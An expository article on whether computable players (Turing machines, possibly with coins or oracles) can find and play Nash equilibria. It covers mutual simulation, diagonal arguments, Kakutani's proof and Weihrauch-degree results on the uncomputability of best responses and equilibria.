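# Nash equilibria among computable players

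## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what is a computable player?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one.

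The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but not how the players would come to play one. How they would do so becomes a precise mathematical problem when the players are computing machines. Each machine's best choice depends on the others' choices, which depend on its own, and a machine may have access only to approximations of the probabilities. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what machines can calculate, provides the tools for working out when such players succeed.

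### Games and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The standard small example is Matching Pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's coin. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

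| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, the loser would have won by turning the coin over, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. A pair of strategies can be stable if the players may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's available actions, and a fixed choice is the special case that puts probability 1 on one action. A strategy's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest.

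Matching Pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Let player 1 choose heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Heads earns player 1 an expected payoff of q, the chance that player 2's coin also shows heads, and tails earns 1 − q. For player 2, who wants the coins to differ, heads earns 1 − p and tails earns p. Suppose q is greater than 1/2. Then player 1's only best response is heads, so p = 1. But player 2's only best response to p = 1 is tails, so q = 0, which contradicts q being greater than 1/2. Similarly, if q is less than 1/2, then p must be 0, so q must be 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore q = 1/2. Player 2 would mix only if heads and tails earn the same, so 1 − p = p, which gives p = 1/2. At p = q = 1/2, every strategy earns either player 1/2, so neither can gain by changing.

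In this equilibrium, player 2 flips a fair coin, so player 1 does equally well with heads, tails or any mixture. Player 1's probability must be 1/2 only because any other value would give player 2 a reason to change. More generally, Nash showed that an equilibrium strategy can give positive probability only to actions that are optimal against the others' strategies, so all the actions a player mixes between must have exactly equal expected payoffs. These ties cause much of the trouble for machines, because no approximation, however fine, is enough to confirm that two numbers are exactly equal.

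Nash's theorem, as worded in the 1951 paper, is that "Every finite game has an equilibrium point." Nash derived it from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in topology. The equilibrium need not be unique. In another of Nash's examples, two players each receive 1 if they pick corresponding actions and lose 10 if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to pick the first action, for both to pick the second, or for each to choose either action with probability 1/2.

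A looser notion allows for small errors. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If u_i(s) is player i's expected payoff when the players use the strategies s, the condition is

u_i(s) ≥ u_i(s with r in place of player i's strategy) − ε

for every player i and every strategy r open to that player. Setting ε = 0 gives back the Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.51 and player 2 with probability 0.5. Player 2 could raise an expected payoff of 0.5 to 0.51 by always choosing tails, and player 1 could gain nothing, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.01. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. Rounding the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium finely enough therefore always leaves an ε-Nash equilibrium, and one in which every probability is a fraction.

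### Machines, numbers and oracles

The usual model of a computing machine is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the contents of that square determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's first examples has four states and prints 010101… forever. Turing also described a universal machine, which computes the same sequence as any machine whose description is on its tape. Logicians generally accept that Turing machines can carry out every step-by-step calculation, so "machine" and "program" mean the same thing below.

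A computable player is a player whose choice is the output of a Turing machine, possibly one that flips coins. An ordinary Turing machine is deterministic, so it can only play a fixed action. To play a mixed strategy, it needs a source of chance. The machines in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) can flip a coin that comes up heads with any rational probability. For example, a program that flips one fair coin and outputs the result plays the equilibrium strategy of Matching Pennies.

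Such a player can use any mixed strategy whose probabilities are computable numbers. Turing called a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal, and showed that π, e and all real algebraic numbers (the real roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) qualify. Equivalently, a number is computable if some machine, given any positive whole number k, returns a fraction within 1/k of it. For example, the sequence 010101…, read as binary digits after the point, is 1/3. To choose heads with probability 1/3, a machine flips a fair coin for each digit in turn, recording 0 or 1, and stops at the first flip that differs from the digit. It plays heads if that flip is 0 and tails if it is 1. Heads comes up with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. The same method works for every computable probability. Conversely, if a coin-flipping machine stops with probability 1,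 then the probability of each of its outputs is computable, because another machine can approximate it by tracing all the possible runs until the unfinished ones have almost no total probability.

Limit-computable numbers form a wider class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes them as numbers that a machine can approximate "to arbitrary but unknown precision". The machine's approximations converge to the right value, but there is no known bound on the error at any stage. An example comes from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Turing's work established that no machine can solve it for all programs. If the programs are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, let h be the number whose i-th binary digit is 1 if program i eventually stops when its input is i, and 0 if it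 runs forever. A machine can start with 0 in every place, run more and more programs for more and more steps, and change a digit to 1 when the corresponding program stops. Each digit changes at most once, so the approximations converge to h. But a 0 that has stood for a million steps may still change, and h is not computable.

An oracle is a device that answers a machine's questions and need not itself be computable. Turing introduced the idea in 1939. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Recursive Functions* describes his version as a machine with an extra read-only tape that already lists the answers to all questions of some kind. For example, a halting oracle answers whether a given ordinary program ever stops. A machine with a halting oracle can compute h, and every other limit-computable number, digit by digit, because "will the guess ever again move by more than 1/100?"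 is a question about whether a certain search program stops. But Fallenstein and colleagues point out that such a machine cannot in general predict another machine that has the same oracle. Their reflective oracles, which may answer some questions at random, are a response to that limit.

Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, makes it possible for programs to refer to themselves. For every computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program n such that n and f(n) compute the same function. A programmer may therefore write a program as if it had its own source code as an extra input. The simplest case is a program that prints its own text. The theorem also covers pairs of programs. If a fixed recipe produces the text of program B from the text of program A, then A can obtain its own text and apply the recipe to get B's, while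 the recipe can write A's text into B. Two players can thus have each other's complete source code without being defined circularly.

### Three questions

Under these definitions, the question "Can machines play a Nash equilibrium?" becomes three questions, and the answer to one need not be the answer to the others.

A two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities are rational, and therefore computable. With three players, a game may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Nash's 1951 paper gives an example, a simplified three-player poker game in which each hand is a single card, high or low. In its only equilibrium, the player who moves first opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. This number is irrational, but it is algebraic and therefore computable, so a coin-flipping machine can open with exactly that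 probability.

Prasad proved in 2009 that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium with computable probabilities, and Halpern and Pass review the argument in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014). A game has an equilibrium exactly when certain polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution, with the players' probabilities as the unknowns. The Tarski–Seidenberg transfer principle implies that if these equations and inequalities have a solution in the real numbers, they also have one in any smaller number system that contains the payoffs and in which positive numbers have square roots and polynomials of odd degree have roots. The computable numbers meet those conditions, and Nash's theorem guarantees a solution in real numbers, so there is also a solution in computable ones.

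Prasad's theorem guarantees, for each game separately, that suitable machines exist. It leaves open whether a single algorithm could take any game's payoffs as input and produce an equilibrium. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, show that such an algorithm exists if the payoffs are integers, but not if they are arbitrary real numbers, which a machine can read only as ever finer approximations.

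A game with one player and two actions shows how both results can hold. One of the actions, left or right, must be at least as good as the other, so one of two trivial machines, "always left" or "always right", plays optimally, and a computable equilibrium exists. But no machine can identify an optimal action from approximate payoffs in every such game. However, Crook and Pauly show that an algorithm can compute the equilibrium of every game whose equilibrium is unique.

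"Finding" an equilibrium also needs a careful definition. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, describe the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which reaches an exact equilibrium of any two-player game with rational payoffs in finitely many steps. They add that no algorithm can do this for games with three or more players, because in some of these games, such as an example of Nash's, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. A machine can keep printing digits of such a probability but can never finish.

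Another question is whether machines that reason about each other can arrive at an equilibrium. No one gives the players a solution, so each must choose a best response to what it expects the others to do. Crook and Pauly connect this to the search for an algorithm, because if every player can work out its own part of an equilibrium, the players together should be able to compute the whole. An algorithm therefore seems necessary, but it is not sufficient, because the players may compute different equilibria. In Nash's game with a penalty of 10, one machine might compute the equilibrium "both first" and the other "both second", and both would lose.

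Players can use the equilibrium probabilities without reasoning about each other. Two programs that ignore each other and flip fair coins are in equilibrium in Matching Pennies, but neither chose to flip a coin because it is a best response. Fallenstein and colleagues consider the harder case, in which the two players are Turing machines with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. Wyeth and colleagues study players with less information, who begin only with beliefs about the others' strategies and revise them as they play. In both settings the problem is circular, because to predict an opponent well, a player must also predict what the opponent will predict about it. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, and its probabilities are trivial to compute, but that doesn't give a machine a way to predict an opponent that is also predicting it.

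## Why can two machines not simply predict each other?

A machine that has its opponent's source code seems to have everything it needs to predict the opponent and choose a best response. The economist Ken Binmore examined this idea in the late 1980s because he was dissatisfied with the foundations of game theory. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he noted that theorists could make a serious case for at least ten rival notions of equilibrium in games where one player's moves give information to another. In the second part (1988), he explored what it would take to model rational players as computing machines.

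Binmore supposed that the machines exchange their Gödel numbers before they play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program's complete text, so each machine starts out knowing the full algorithm that produces the other's behaviour. Players in an ordinary equilibrium know less. As Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, they know how the others behave, probably from having observed them.

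Rubinstein also explains why the players in such a model should be programs rather than arbitrary rules for responding to opponents. Suppose every rule that assigns an action to each possible opponent counted as a player. With two actions and n players, there would be 2ⁿ rules, which is more than n. Cantor's theorem extends this to infinite collections, so no collection of players can contain every rule for responding to its own members. Programs avoid this problem because each has a finite text, which another program can take as input.

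### Mutual simulation

Let program A play Matching Pennies as player 1, who wants the coins to match, and let program B play as player 2. Each program has the other's text, and by the recursion theorem it can also obtain its own. The obvious way to predict an opponent is to run it:

- A runs B, giving it A's text as input, waits for B's choice and plays the same side.
- B runs A, giving it B's text as input, waits for A's choice and plays the opposite side.

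If machines A and B each try to predict the other by simulating it, then A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, that simulated A simulates B, and so on. Each simulation must wait for the one inside it to finish, and because the nesting never ends, none of them finishes.

If programs A and B must each finish simulating the other before choosing, neither ever stops. Suppose that A stops after n steps. Simulating a step takes at least one step, and A must finish simulating B before it chooses, so B must stop after some smaller number of steps, m. But B must also finish simulating A, so n must be smaller than m. Since m and n cannot each be smaller than the other, neither program stops. Faster machines would only go through the levels of nested simulation more quickly.

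The loop is a fault in the method rather than a result of conflicting interests, since it would also occur in a game where both players win by matching. A program could instead end its simulation at random with some small probability, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. It could also try to prove a theorem about what its opponent will do, without running the opponent's program.

In Matching Pennies, however, no method lets two deterministic programs both succeed, as Fallenstein and colleagues explain. Suppose A plays heads. If B predicts this, B plays tails. If A predicts that, A plays tails too, which contradicts the supposition. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. At least one program must therefore predict wrongly, fail to act on its prediction, or never finish.

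If two deterministic programs predict each other correctly and both choose best responses, their actions form a Nash equilibrium in which neither randomizes. Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium, so two programs cannot both predict correctly and best-respond in that game. A game in which both players win by matching has two such equilibria, so correct mutual prediction is consistent there, although simulation does not produce it.

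### The diagonal argument

The contradiction in Matching Pennies shows that one of the two programs must fail, but it leaves open the possibility that the other is a perfect player. Perhaps player 2 has some ingenious program R that stops on every opponent's text and always plays a best response to what that opponent does. Diagonalization rules this out by constructing an opponent, D, for player 1:

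1. D obtains its own text, using the recursion theorem.
2. D runs R, giving it D's text as input.
3. D plays whichever side R plays.

By assumption R always stops, so D stops too. Let R(D) be the side R plays when it reads D's text, and D(R) the side D plays when it reads R's text. By construction D(R) = R(D), so the coins match and R loses. A best response would require R(D) ≠ D(R), so no such R can exist. If the supposed perfect program belongs to player 1, an opponent that plays the opposite side defeats it in the same way.

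D does not loop forever as A and B did, because we assume that R always halts. If R tries to simulate D, neither halts, so R fails. R's designer could add a rule for recognizing D, but that would change R's text, and the same method would produce a new opponent that defeats the altered program.

Rubinstein gives a closely related result about halting: no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether that machine will stop when given the predictor's text. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that asks it about the program itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Rubinstein also shows that a machine can run any opponent on its own text and correctly report the result whenever the opponent stops, but it cannot identify every opponent that never stops.

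In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore argued that a universal Turing machine can predict the opposing machines, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". In this sense, he argued, perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. An outside observer of Matching Pennies can simulate both players if both halt. But a player's prediction affects its own choice, which may in turn affect the choice it is trying to predict.

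The economist Luca Anderlini formally proved in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, Chen (2010) counts papers by Binmore, Anderlini and the economist David Canning among the first on games whose players must use computable strategies.

### What happens when a program never chooses

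A game's payoff table has no entry for a player who hasn't chosen an action. Rubinstein therefore gives each player a default action, which the player takes if its program never stops or stops with an output that isn't an available action. Rubinstein calls this an arbitrary assumption, but whether a perfect player exists can depend on it.

In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, two players gain by choosing the same action but disagree about which action is better. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

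| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: b | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose that either player plays b by default if their program never stops. Let player 1's program simulate the opponent and copy its output. If the opponent stops with a or b, player 1 matches it, which is the best response. If the opponent never stops, neither does player 1's program, so both players take the default b and match again. The program therefore plays a best response to every opponent, without ever detecting that some of them run forever.

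Rubinstein generalizes the example. If the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program whose action is always a best response to the opponent's. When two such programs simulate each other, both run forever, so the players take their default actions, which are in equilibrium. If the defaults in the Battle of the Sexes differ, no program can always achieve a best response, because an opponent can simulate player 1's program and choose the other action. If the simulation never ends, both players take their defaults, which don't match.

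In Matching Pennies, the default assigned to programs that never choose can decide who wins. Suppose the default is heads for both players. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, can use a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result. This program beats every opponent, because it either copies the opponent's choice or, if the opponent never chooses, also fails to choose, and both coins default to heads. If the two defaults differ, player 2 has the advantage instead. This does not conflict with the diagonal argument, which concerns programs that always stop.

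Rubinstein's next example is a game in which player 1 cannot have a perfect program, even though the game has an obvious equilibrium. The default is again b for both players.

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

If player 2 plays a, player 1's best response is a, and if player 2 plays b, it is c. If player 1's program never stops, player 1 plays the default, b, which is never a best response. A perfect program for player 1 would therefore always have to stop and choose a or c. But player 2 can use a program that simulates player 1's and then plays b if player 1 chooses a, or plays a if player 1 chooses c. Player 1 makes the wrong choice in both cases.

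Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much about bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited abilities, from results of this kind. In Rubinstein's view, the more interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and the ability to compute and observe. Researchers have studied those limits separately. Chen describes a large literature in which theorists model players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and ask how much memory a strategy needs. The diagonal argument applies even to machines with unlimited time and memory, so more computing power cannot remove the obstacle, but a person or a real computer will usually run out of time long before reaching it.

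Theorists also disagree about whether game theory needs machine players. In an essay on the foundations of the subject, Binmore argued that theorists who want to explain how players consciously choose must model them as computing machines. In a published discussion of the essay, Dekel agreed that theorists had neglected how players reach an equilibrium, but found the focus on machines too restrictive. Dekel argued that treating automatons as a good model of human decisions is itself a hypothesis, one that rests on intuition just as psychological assumptions do. This objection affects what the theorems can explain about people, but not what they establish about programs.

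### Why a halting oracle does not help

In Rubinstein's three-by-two game, prediction can fail even against an opponent that does not react to player 1. For any program P, player 2 could use the program "run P, and if it stops, play a". If P stops, player 2 plays a and player 1 should play a. If P runs forever, player 2 takes the default b and player 1 should play c. A program that always gave player 1 the right action would therefore solve the halting problem.

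A halting oracle removes this difficulty. Player 1 can ask it whether P stops, and can predict any other ordinary opponent in a similar way. To find out whether an opponent will play a, player 1 writes a test program that runs the opponent, stops if the output is a, and otherwise loops forever. Player 1 then asks the oracle whether the test program stops. Player 1 can check for b in the same way, and if both answers are no, the opponent will take its default. In Matching Pennies, a player with a halting oracle would beat every ordinary deterministic program.

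If only one player has a halting oracle, the players are not machines of the same kind. If both have one, the opponent's program may call the oracle, and a halting oracle works only for programs that make no such calls. Player 1 can still simulate the opponent step by step, using the oracle to handle each of the opponent's calls. But if the opponent does the same, each player simulates the other simulating it, and neither simulation finishes.

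The diagonal argument also applies when both players can use the halting oracle. Suppose that R always stops and plays a best response to every opponent that may use the same oracle. D can then obtain its own text, run R on it, pass R's queries to the oracle, and copy R's coin, so R loses as before. A stronger oracle could answer queries about machines that use the halting oracle, but the same argument would apply if both players had the stronger oracle.

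Fallenstein and colleagues state the general problem as a version of the liar paradox. If programs could use a procedure that determines the output of any program, including those that use the procedure, then a program could predict its own output and return something else. No procedure with definite answers can be right about that program, which is why reflective oracles randomize some of their answers.

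### Rationality on a restricted domain

The diagonal argument rules out a program that plays a best response to every opponent, but a theorist could reasonably ask for less. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) considers two players who choose using computable algorithms that are common knowledge, meaning each player knows both algorithms, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Canning shows that the players can act rationally if we consider only a natural subset of solvable games and only opponents who use rational algorithms, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

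Restricting opponents to rational ones solves player 1's problem in Rubinstein's three-by-two game. Player 2 does better with a than with b whatever player 1 does, so a rational player 2 plays a. The trivial program "always play a" is therefore a best response to every rational opponent, and the outcome is the equilibrium in which both play a and each receives 3. The opponent that defeated every program for player 1 is no longer a counterexample, because it makes player 1's choice wrong only by choosing badly itself. When player 1 chooses a, that opponent plays b and receives 2, although a would have earned it 3.

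Player 1 has to assume that the opponent is rational, because no program can check this in every case, even with the opponent's full text. In the same game, the opponent "run P, and if it stops, play a" is rational exactly when P stops, so a program that could always tell rational opponents from irrational ones would again solve the halting problem.

Excluding irrational opponents is not enough in general if every game is still allowed. In Matching Pennies, program D defeats R by playing a best response to it, so D is irrational only if it plays badly against someone else. Anderlini found that the impossibility remains even when all the machines considered are economically optimizing. Canning's positive result therefore depends on restricting the games as well. For deterministic algorithms, Matching Pennies must be excluded because two such algorithms that respond optimally to each other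 would reach an equilibrium without randomization, and the game has no such equilibrium.

Canning also shows that rationality is possible on many other domains, where a domain is a set of games together with a set of opposing algorithms. But each domain requires its own solution algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, always choosing a is a best response among players who always choose a, and the same holds for b. If a player from one group meets a player from the other, both receive 0, although each was rational within its own group. Canning's theorem therefore does not supply a program that a player could safely use without knowing its domain.

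If the programs can flip coins, they can play the equilibrium of Matching Pennies. An opponent then has to predict a probability instead of a definite action, and respond to that. But Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, found that even when a game has a computable equilibrium, the players' best-response functions need not be computable.

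## Which step of Nash's existence proof can a machine not carry out?

Nash's proof uses the whole set of a player's best responses without selecting one. A machine that plays the game must select one, often with only approximations of its opponent's probabilities. Approximations are enough to find a best response unless two actions are tied for best, but a player who mixes in equilibrium is always choosing between tied actions.

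### The proof by Kakutani's theorem

Nash (1950) proved the theorem in about a page in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player, and Nash treated each profile as a point in a space. In Matching Pennies, where player 1 chooses heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the profiles are the points (p, q) of a square with sides of length 1. The space of profiles of any finite game is compact, which here means bounded and containing its boundary. It is also convex, which means it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

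In Nash's terms, one profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. The best-response correspondence assigns to each profile the set of all profiles that counter it. In Matching Pennies, each player's part of that set depends only on the other player's probability of heads:

| Opponent's probability of heads | Player 1's best responses | Player 2's best responses |
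|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | p = 0 | q = 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | every p from 0 to 1 | every q from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | p = 1 | q = 0 |

For example, only (1, 0) counters (0.8, 0.8), but every profile counters (1/2, 1/2). So (1/2, 1/2) counters itself, which is what it means to be an equilibrium.

The proof relies on three properties of the correspondence:

- Its sets are never empty. Each player has finitely many actions, so at least one of them has the highest expected payoff.
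- Its sets are convex. If two strategies both earn a player the highest possible payoff, so does any mixture of them, because the mixture earns a weighted average of the two.
- Its graph is closed. Suppose that the profiles P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ counters Pₙ. Then Q counters P. Expected payoffs vary continuously, so if one strategy earns at least as much as another all along the sequence, it also does so in the limit.

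Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, published in 1941, covers this case. As Glicksberg (1952) states it, a correspondence from a compact convex set in Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point if it has these three properties. A fixed point is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. Here, a fixed point is a profile that counters itself, which is an equilibrium, so every finite game has one.

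Ties matter to the proof because of the convexity condition. If players in Matching Pennies could answer a tie only with pure heads or pure tails, the sets in the middle row of the table would contain just 0 and 1, and the correspondence would have no fixed point. The range of mixtures at 1/2 joins the two halves of the graph and contains the equilibrium.

A computer can check an existence proof of this kind. *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) derives Nash's theorem from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. But this verification involves only the finite text of the argument and does not produce an equilibrium of any particular game.

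### Choosing one best response

Suppose a machine plays Matching Pennies as player 1. It receives player 2's probability of heads, q, as an endless list of fractions q₀, q₁, q₂, …, where qₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of q. This is the standard way to give a machine a real number, and Pauly compares it to repeating a physical measurement with growing precision (*How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?*, 2010). The machine must produce a similar list for its own probability of heads, p.

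If q is not 1/2, the machine reads fractions until one differs from 1/2 by more than its possible error, and it can then pick the better side. For q = 0.51, it needs to read no further than q₈. If q = 1/2, the machine reads forever, even though any answer would have been correct.

No machine can always produce a best response. Suppose one could, and give it the list 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …. At some point it must output a number a within 1/4 of its own probability p. Suppose it has read as far as q_N by then. The fractions it has read are also correct approximations of 1/2 + 2^(−N) and 1/2 − 2^(−N), so it would output the same a if q were either of those values and the list began with the same fractions. But the only best response to the first is p = 1 and the only best response to the second is p = 0, and a cannot be within 1/4 of both.

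Any function that a machine computes from approximations of its input is continuous. The machine computes each approximation of the output from finitely many approximations of the input, so that output approximation remains valid after a small enough change in the input. Player 1's best response in Matching Pennies jumps from tails to heads at q = 1/2, and no choice of value at the jump makes it continuous, so no machine can compute it. Matching Pennies therefore illustrates Prasad's finding that a game may have a computable equilibrium even though the players' best-response functions are not computable.

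Kakutani's theorem requires a closed graph, which is a weaker condition than continuity. The theorem allows a player's best response to jump, provided that both values and everything between them count as best responses at the jump. The proof can use that whole range, but a machine has to choose part of it after reading finitely many of the fractions that approximate its input.

Another proof replaces the jump with a gradual adjustment. Lin sketches this version, which uses Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. Let x(s) be the probability that a player gives to action s, and let gain(s) be what the player would gain by switching to s entirely, or 0 if there is nothing to gain. The adjusted probability is

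(x(s) + gain(s)) / (1 + the sum of the player's gains over all actions).

All players adjust their strategies at once, and the equilibria are the profiles that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, player 1 would gain 0.01 by switching to heads, so the adjustment raises p to 0.51/1.01, or about 0.505, whereas the best response is p = 1.

A machine can compute this adjustment from approximations, since it involves only addition, division by numbers of at least 1, and taking the larger of a number and 0. The difficult step is finding the fixed point. Repeating the adjustment doesn't find it in Matching Pennies, because near (1/2, 1/2) each round rotates the profile around the equilibrium and moves it about 12% further away. Crook and Pauly note that Brouwer's theorem, which covers continuous functions in general, has no constructive proof. They cite a 1963 result by Orevkov,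 who built a computable function from a square to itself that moves every computable point, so all its fixed points are uncomputable. But the adjustment function of a game with computable payoffs always has a computable fixed point, because such a game always has a computable equilibrium.

Logicians have also compared the theorems by the axioms required to prove them. Peng (2017), in *Logical Investigations of Various Games*, shows that a variant of Kakutani's theorem is equivalent to the axiom system ACA₀, while a weaker system, WKL₀, suffices to prove Nash's theorem for finite games. The short proof using Kakutani's theorem therefore relies on stronger axioms than necessary.

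### Why coin flips do not help

Flipping coins does not let a machine reliably choose the right action near a tie. Suppose the machine, given the list 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …, eventually plays heads or tails with probability 1. Then there is some N such that, with probability at least 0.98, it acts without reading beyond q_N. As before, the true value of q could be 1/2 + 2^(−N), which makes tails a mistake, or 1/2 − 2^(−N), which makes heads a mistake. The machine behaves identically in the two cases until it has read past q_N, so its probabilities of error in the two cases add up to at least 0.98, and in one of them it errs with probability at least 0.49.

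This mistake lowers player 1's payoff very little, since the two actions' payoffs differ by only 2^(1−N). Prasad showed that approximate equilibria and error-prone responses are computable. But the machine does not play an exact best response, no matter how many coins it flips.

One might object that real players have more than a list of fractions. If player 1 has player 2's source code, perhaps it can work out whether q is exactly 1/2. The following family of opponents, one for each program number e, shows that it can't always do so. Opponent e plays as player 2:

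1. It flips a fair coin until the coin first shows heads, and counts the flips. Call the count n.
2. It runs program number e, with e as the input, for n steps.
3. If the program has stopped with the output "heads", the opponent plays tails. If the output is "tails", it plays heads. Otherwise it flips a fair coin and plays the result.

Each of these opponents makes a choice with probability 1. If program e never stops, q = 1/2. If it stops at step t and outputs "heads", q = 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ, because the count reaches t with probability 2^(1−t) and the opponent then plays tails for certain instead of with probability 1/2. If it outputs "tails", q = 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ.

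Suppose that a machine M, which may flip coins, reads the source code of any opponent in this family and plays a best response to it. M's probability of heads against opponent e is then a computable number. A programmer could therefore write a program, number d, that takes e as input, approximates this probability to within 1/4, and outputs "heads" if the approximation is above 1/2 and "tails" if not.

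M fails against opponent d whether program d outputs "heads" or "tails" on input d. If it outputs "heads", opponent d leans towards tails, so M should never play heads, but M plays heads with probability greater than 1/4. If it outputs "tails", opponent d leans towards heads, so M should always play heads, but M plays heads with probability at most 3/4.

Every opponent in this family has a trivial best response, either "always heads" or "always tails", but no single machine can read each opponent's code and always find the right one. Unlike the opponent in the earlier diagonal argument, opponent d is designed only to be almost exactly balanced, not to win. Leaning to one side earns it no more than a fair coin would earn against an equilibrium player.

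### How uncomputable is an equilibrium?

A machine that cannot compute best responses may still be able to compute an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for example, the equilibrium probabilities are all 1/2. Pauly therefore studied the task of finding an equilibrium directly. The input is a two-player game whose real-number payoffs are given as approximations, and the output is any one of its equilibria.

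To compare this task with others, Pauly used Weihrauch reducibility. Problem A reduces to problem B if one computable procedure turns every input for A into an input for B, and another takes the original input and any correct answer to B and produces a correct answer to A. A machine could then solve A if an oracle solved B for it once. Two problems are equivalent if each reduces to the other, and A is strictly easier than B if A reduces to B but B does not reduce to A.

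No machine can always solve a one-player game with two actions from approximate payoffs. Solving the game amounts to picking the larger of two real numbers, with either answer allowed in a tie. Suppose a machine is given two payoffs whose approximations are all 0, and it picks the first after reading N approximations of each. Those approximations would also fit a second payoff of 2^(−N), which would make the answer wrong.

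Pauly showed that this problem is equivalent to what logicians call the lesser limited principle of omniscience. The task is to pick out a sequence of zeros when given two endless sequences of digits, at least one of which is all zeros. To reduce this task to a choice between payoffs, a machine converts each sequence into a payoff that stays at 0 while the digits are 0 and becomes slightly negative if a nonzero digit appears. The larger payoff then belongs to a sequence of zeros. A finite number of such comparisons is enough to choose among more than two actions, or to find an equilibrium without randomization in a two-player game that has one.

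Mixed equilibria are harder to find, and Pauly measures the difference using robust division, a version of division that allows a zero divisor. The input is two real numbers with 0 ≤ x ≤ y. The answer must be x/y if y is positive, and can be any number from 0 to 1 if y is 0. A machine can compute x/y when y is guaranteed not to be 0. Without that guarantee, it must start printing an answer while x and y both still look like 0, and they may then turn out to be tiny numbers whose quotient doesn't match what it has printed.

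A modified Matching Pennies performs this division. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | x, −x | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 0 | y − x, x − y |

Let player 2 choose tails with probability t. Heads earns player 1 x(1 − t), and tails earns (y − x)t. When x and y − x are both positive, neither player can settle on a single action in equilibrium, so these payoffs must be equal, which gives t = x/y. With x = 1 and y = 3, player 2 chooses tails with probability 1/3, and both of player 1's actions earn 2/3. Pauly's *How Discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (2009), an earlier version of the work, also gives the equilibria when one of the two winning payoffs is 0. Player 2 then always picks the side on which player 1 can win nothing, so t is 0 or 1 and still equals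 x/y. If y is 0, all the payoffs are 0, so every t from 0 to 1 is both part of an equilibrium and a permitted answer to the division. A machine that could find an equilibrium of every game of this form could therefore carry out robust division.

The example also shows why small payoffs cause large errors. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged but can make the differences between payoffs too small to show up in any given approximation. Arbitrarily close to the all-zero game, there are some games whose unique equilibrium has t = 0, others where it has t = 1/2, and others where it has t = 1.

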